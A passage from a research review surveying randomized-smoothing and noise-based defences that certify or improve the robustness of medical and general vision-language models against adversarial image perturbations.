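Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, extended this work to the image side of the model. Their few-shot version learns extra input vectors for the image and the text. Their zero-shot version uses noisy copies of the test image to adjust small LoRA matrices on the image side. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods across several medical models and imaging types. The zero-shot version raises the same objection as before because it adjusts the weights for each test image, so the few-shot version is again the safer basis for a guarantee.

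Multiple-choice questions suit smoothing because votes for a letter are easy to count. Free-text answers need a rule for which ones count as the same vote. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, use a separate classifier to sort the outputs, and their guarantee allows for a limited rate of sorting errors. They also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough with little loss. When the vote is nearly unanimous, however, using fewer samples can more than halve the certified radius. At σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, 10,000 matching votes certify a radius of 0.80, while 100 certify 0.38.

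Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) smooth the encoder's features instead of the final answer. They prove a lower bound on the cosine similarity between an image's clean and attacked features for any perturbation within an L2 budget. This would directly constrain the kind of attack that Banerjee and Saifuddin ran on MedGemma, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answer stays the same. A small change in the features may be enough to change "left lung base" to "right lung base".

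Adding noise can also improve robustness without providing a certificate. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adding random noise to each image before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA model raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise partly undid the attack, raising the similarity between attacked and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71. The benefit survived an attack that averaged its gradient over many noisy copies, but the researchers say it doesn't extend to attackers who know everything about the defence and fully adapt to it.
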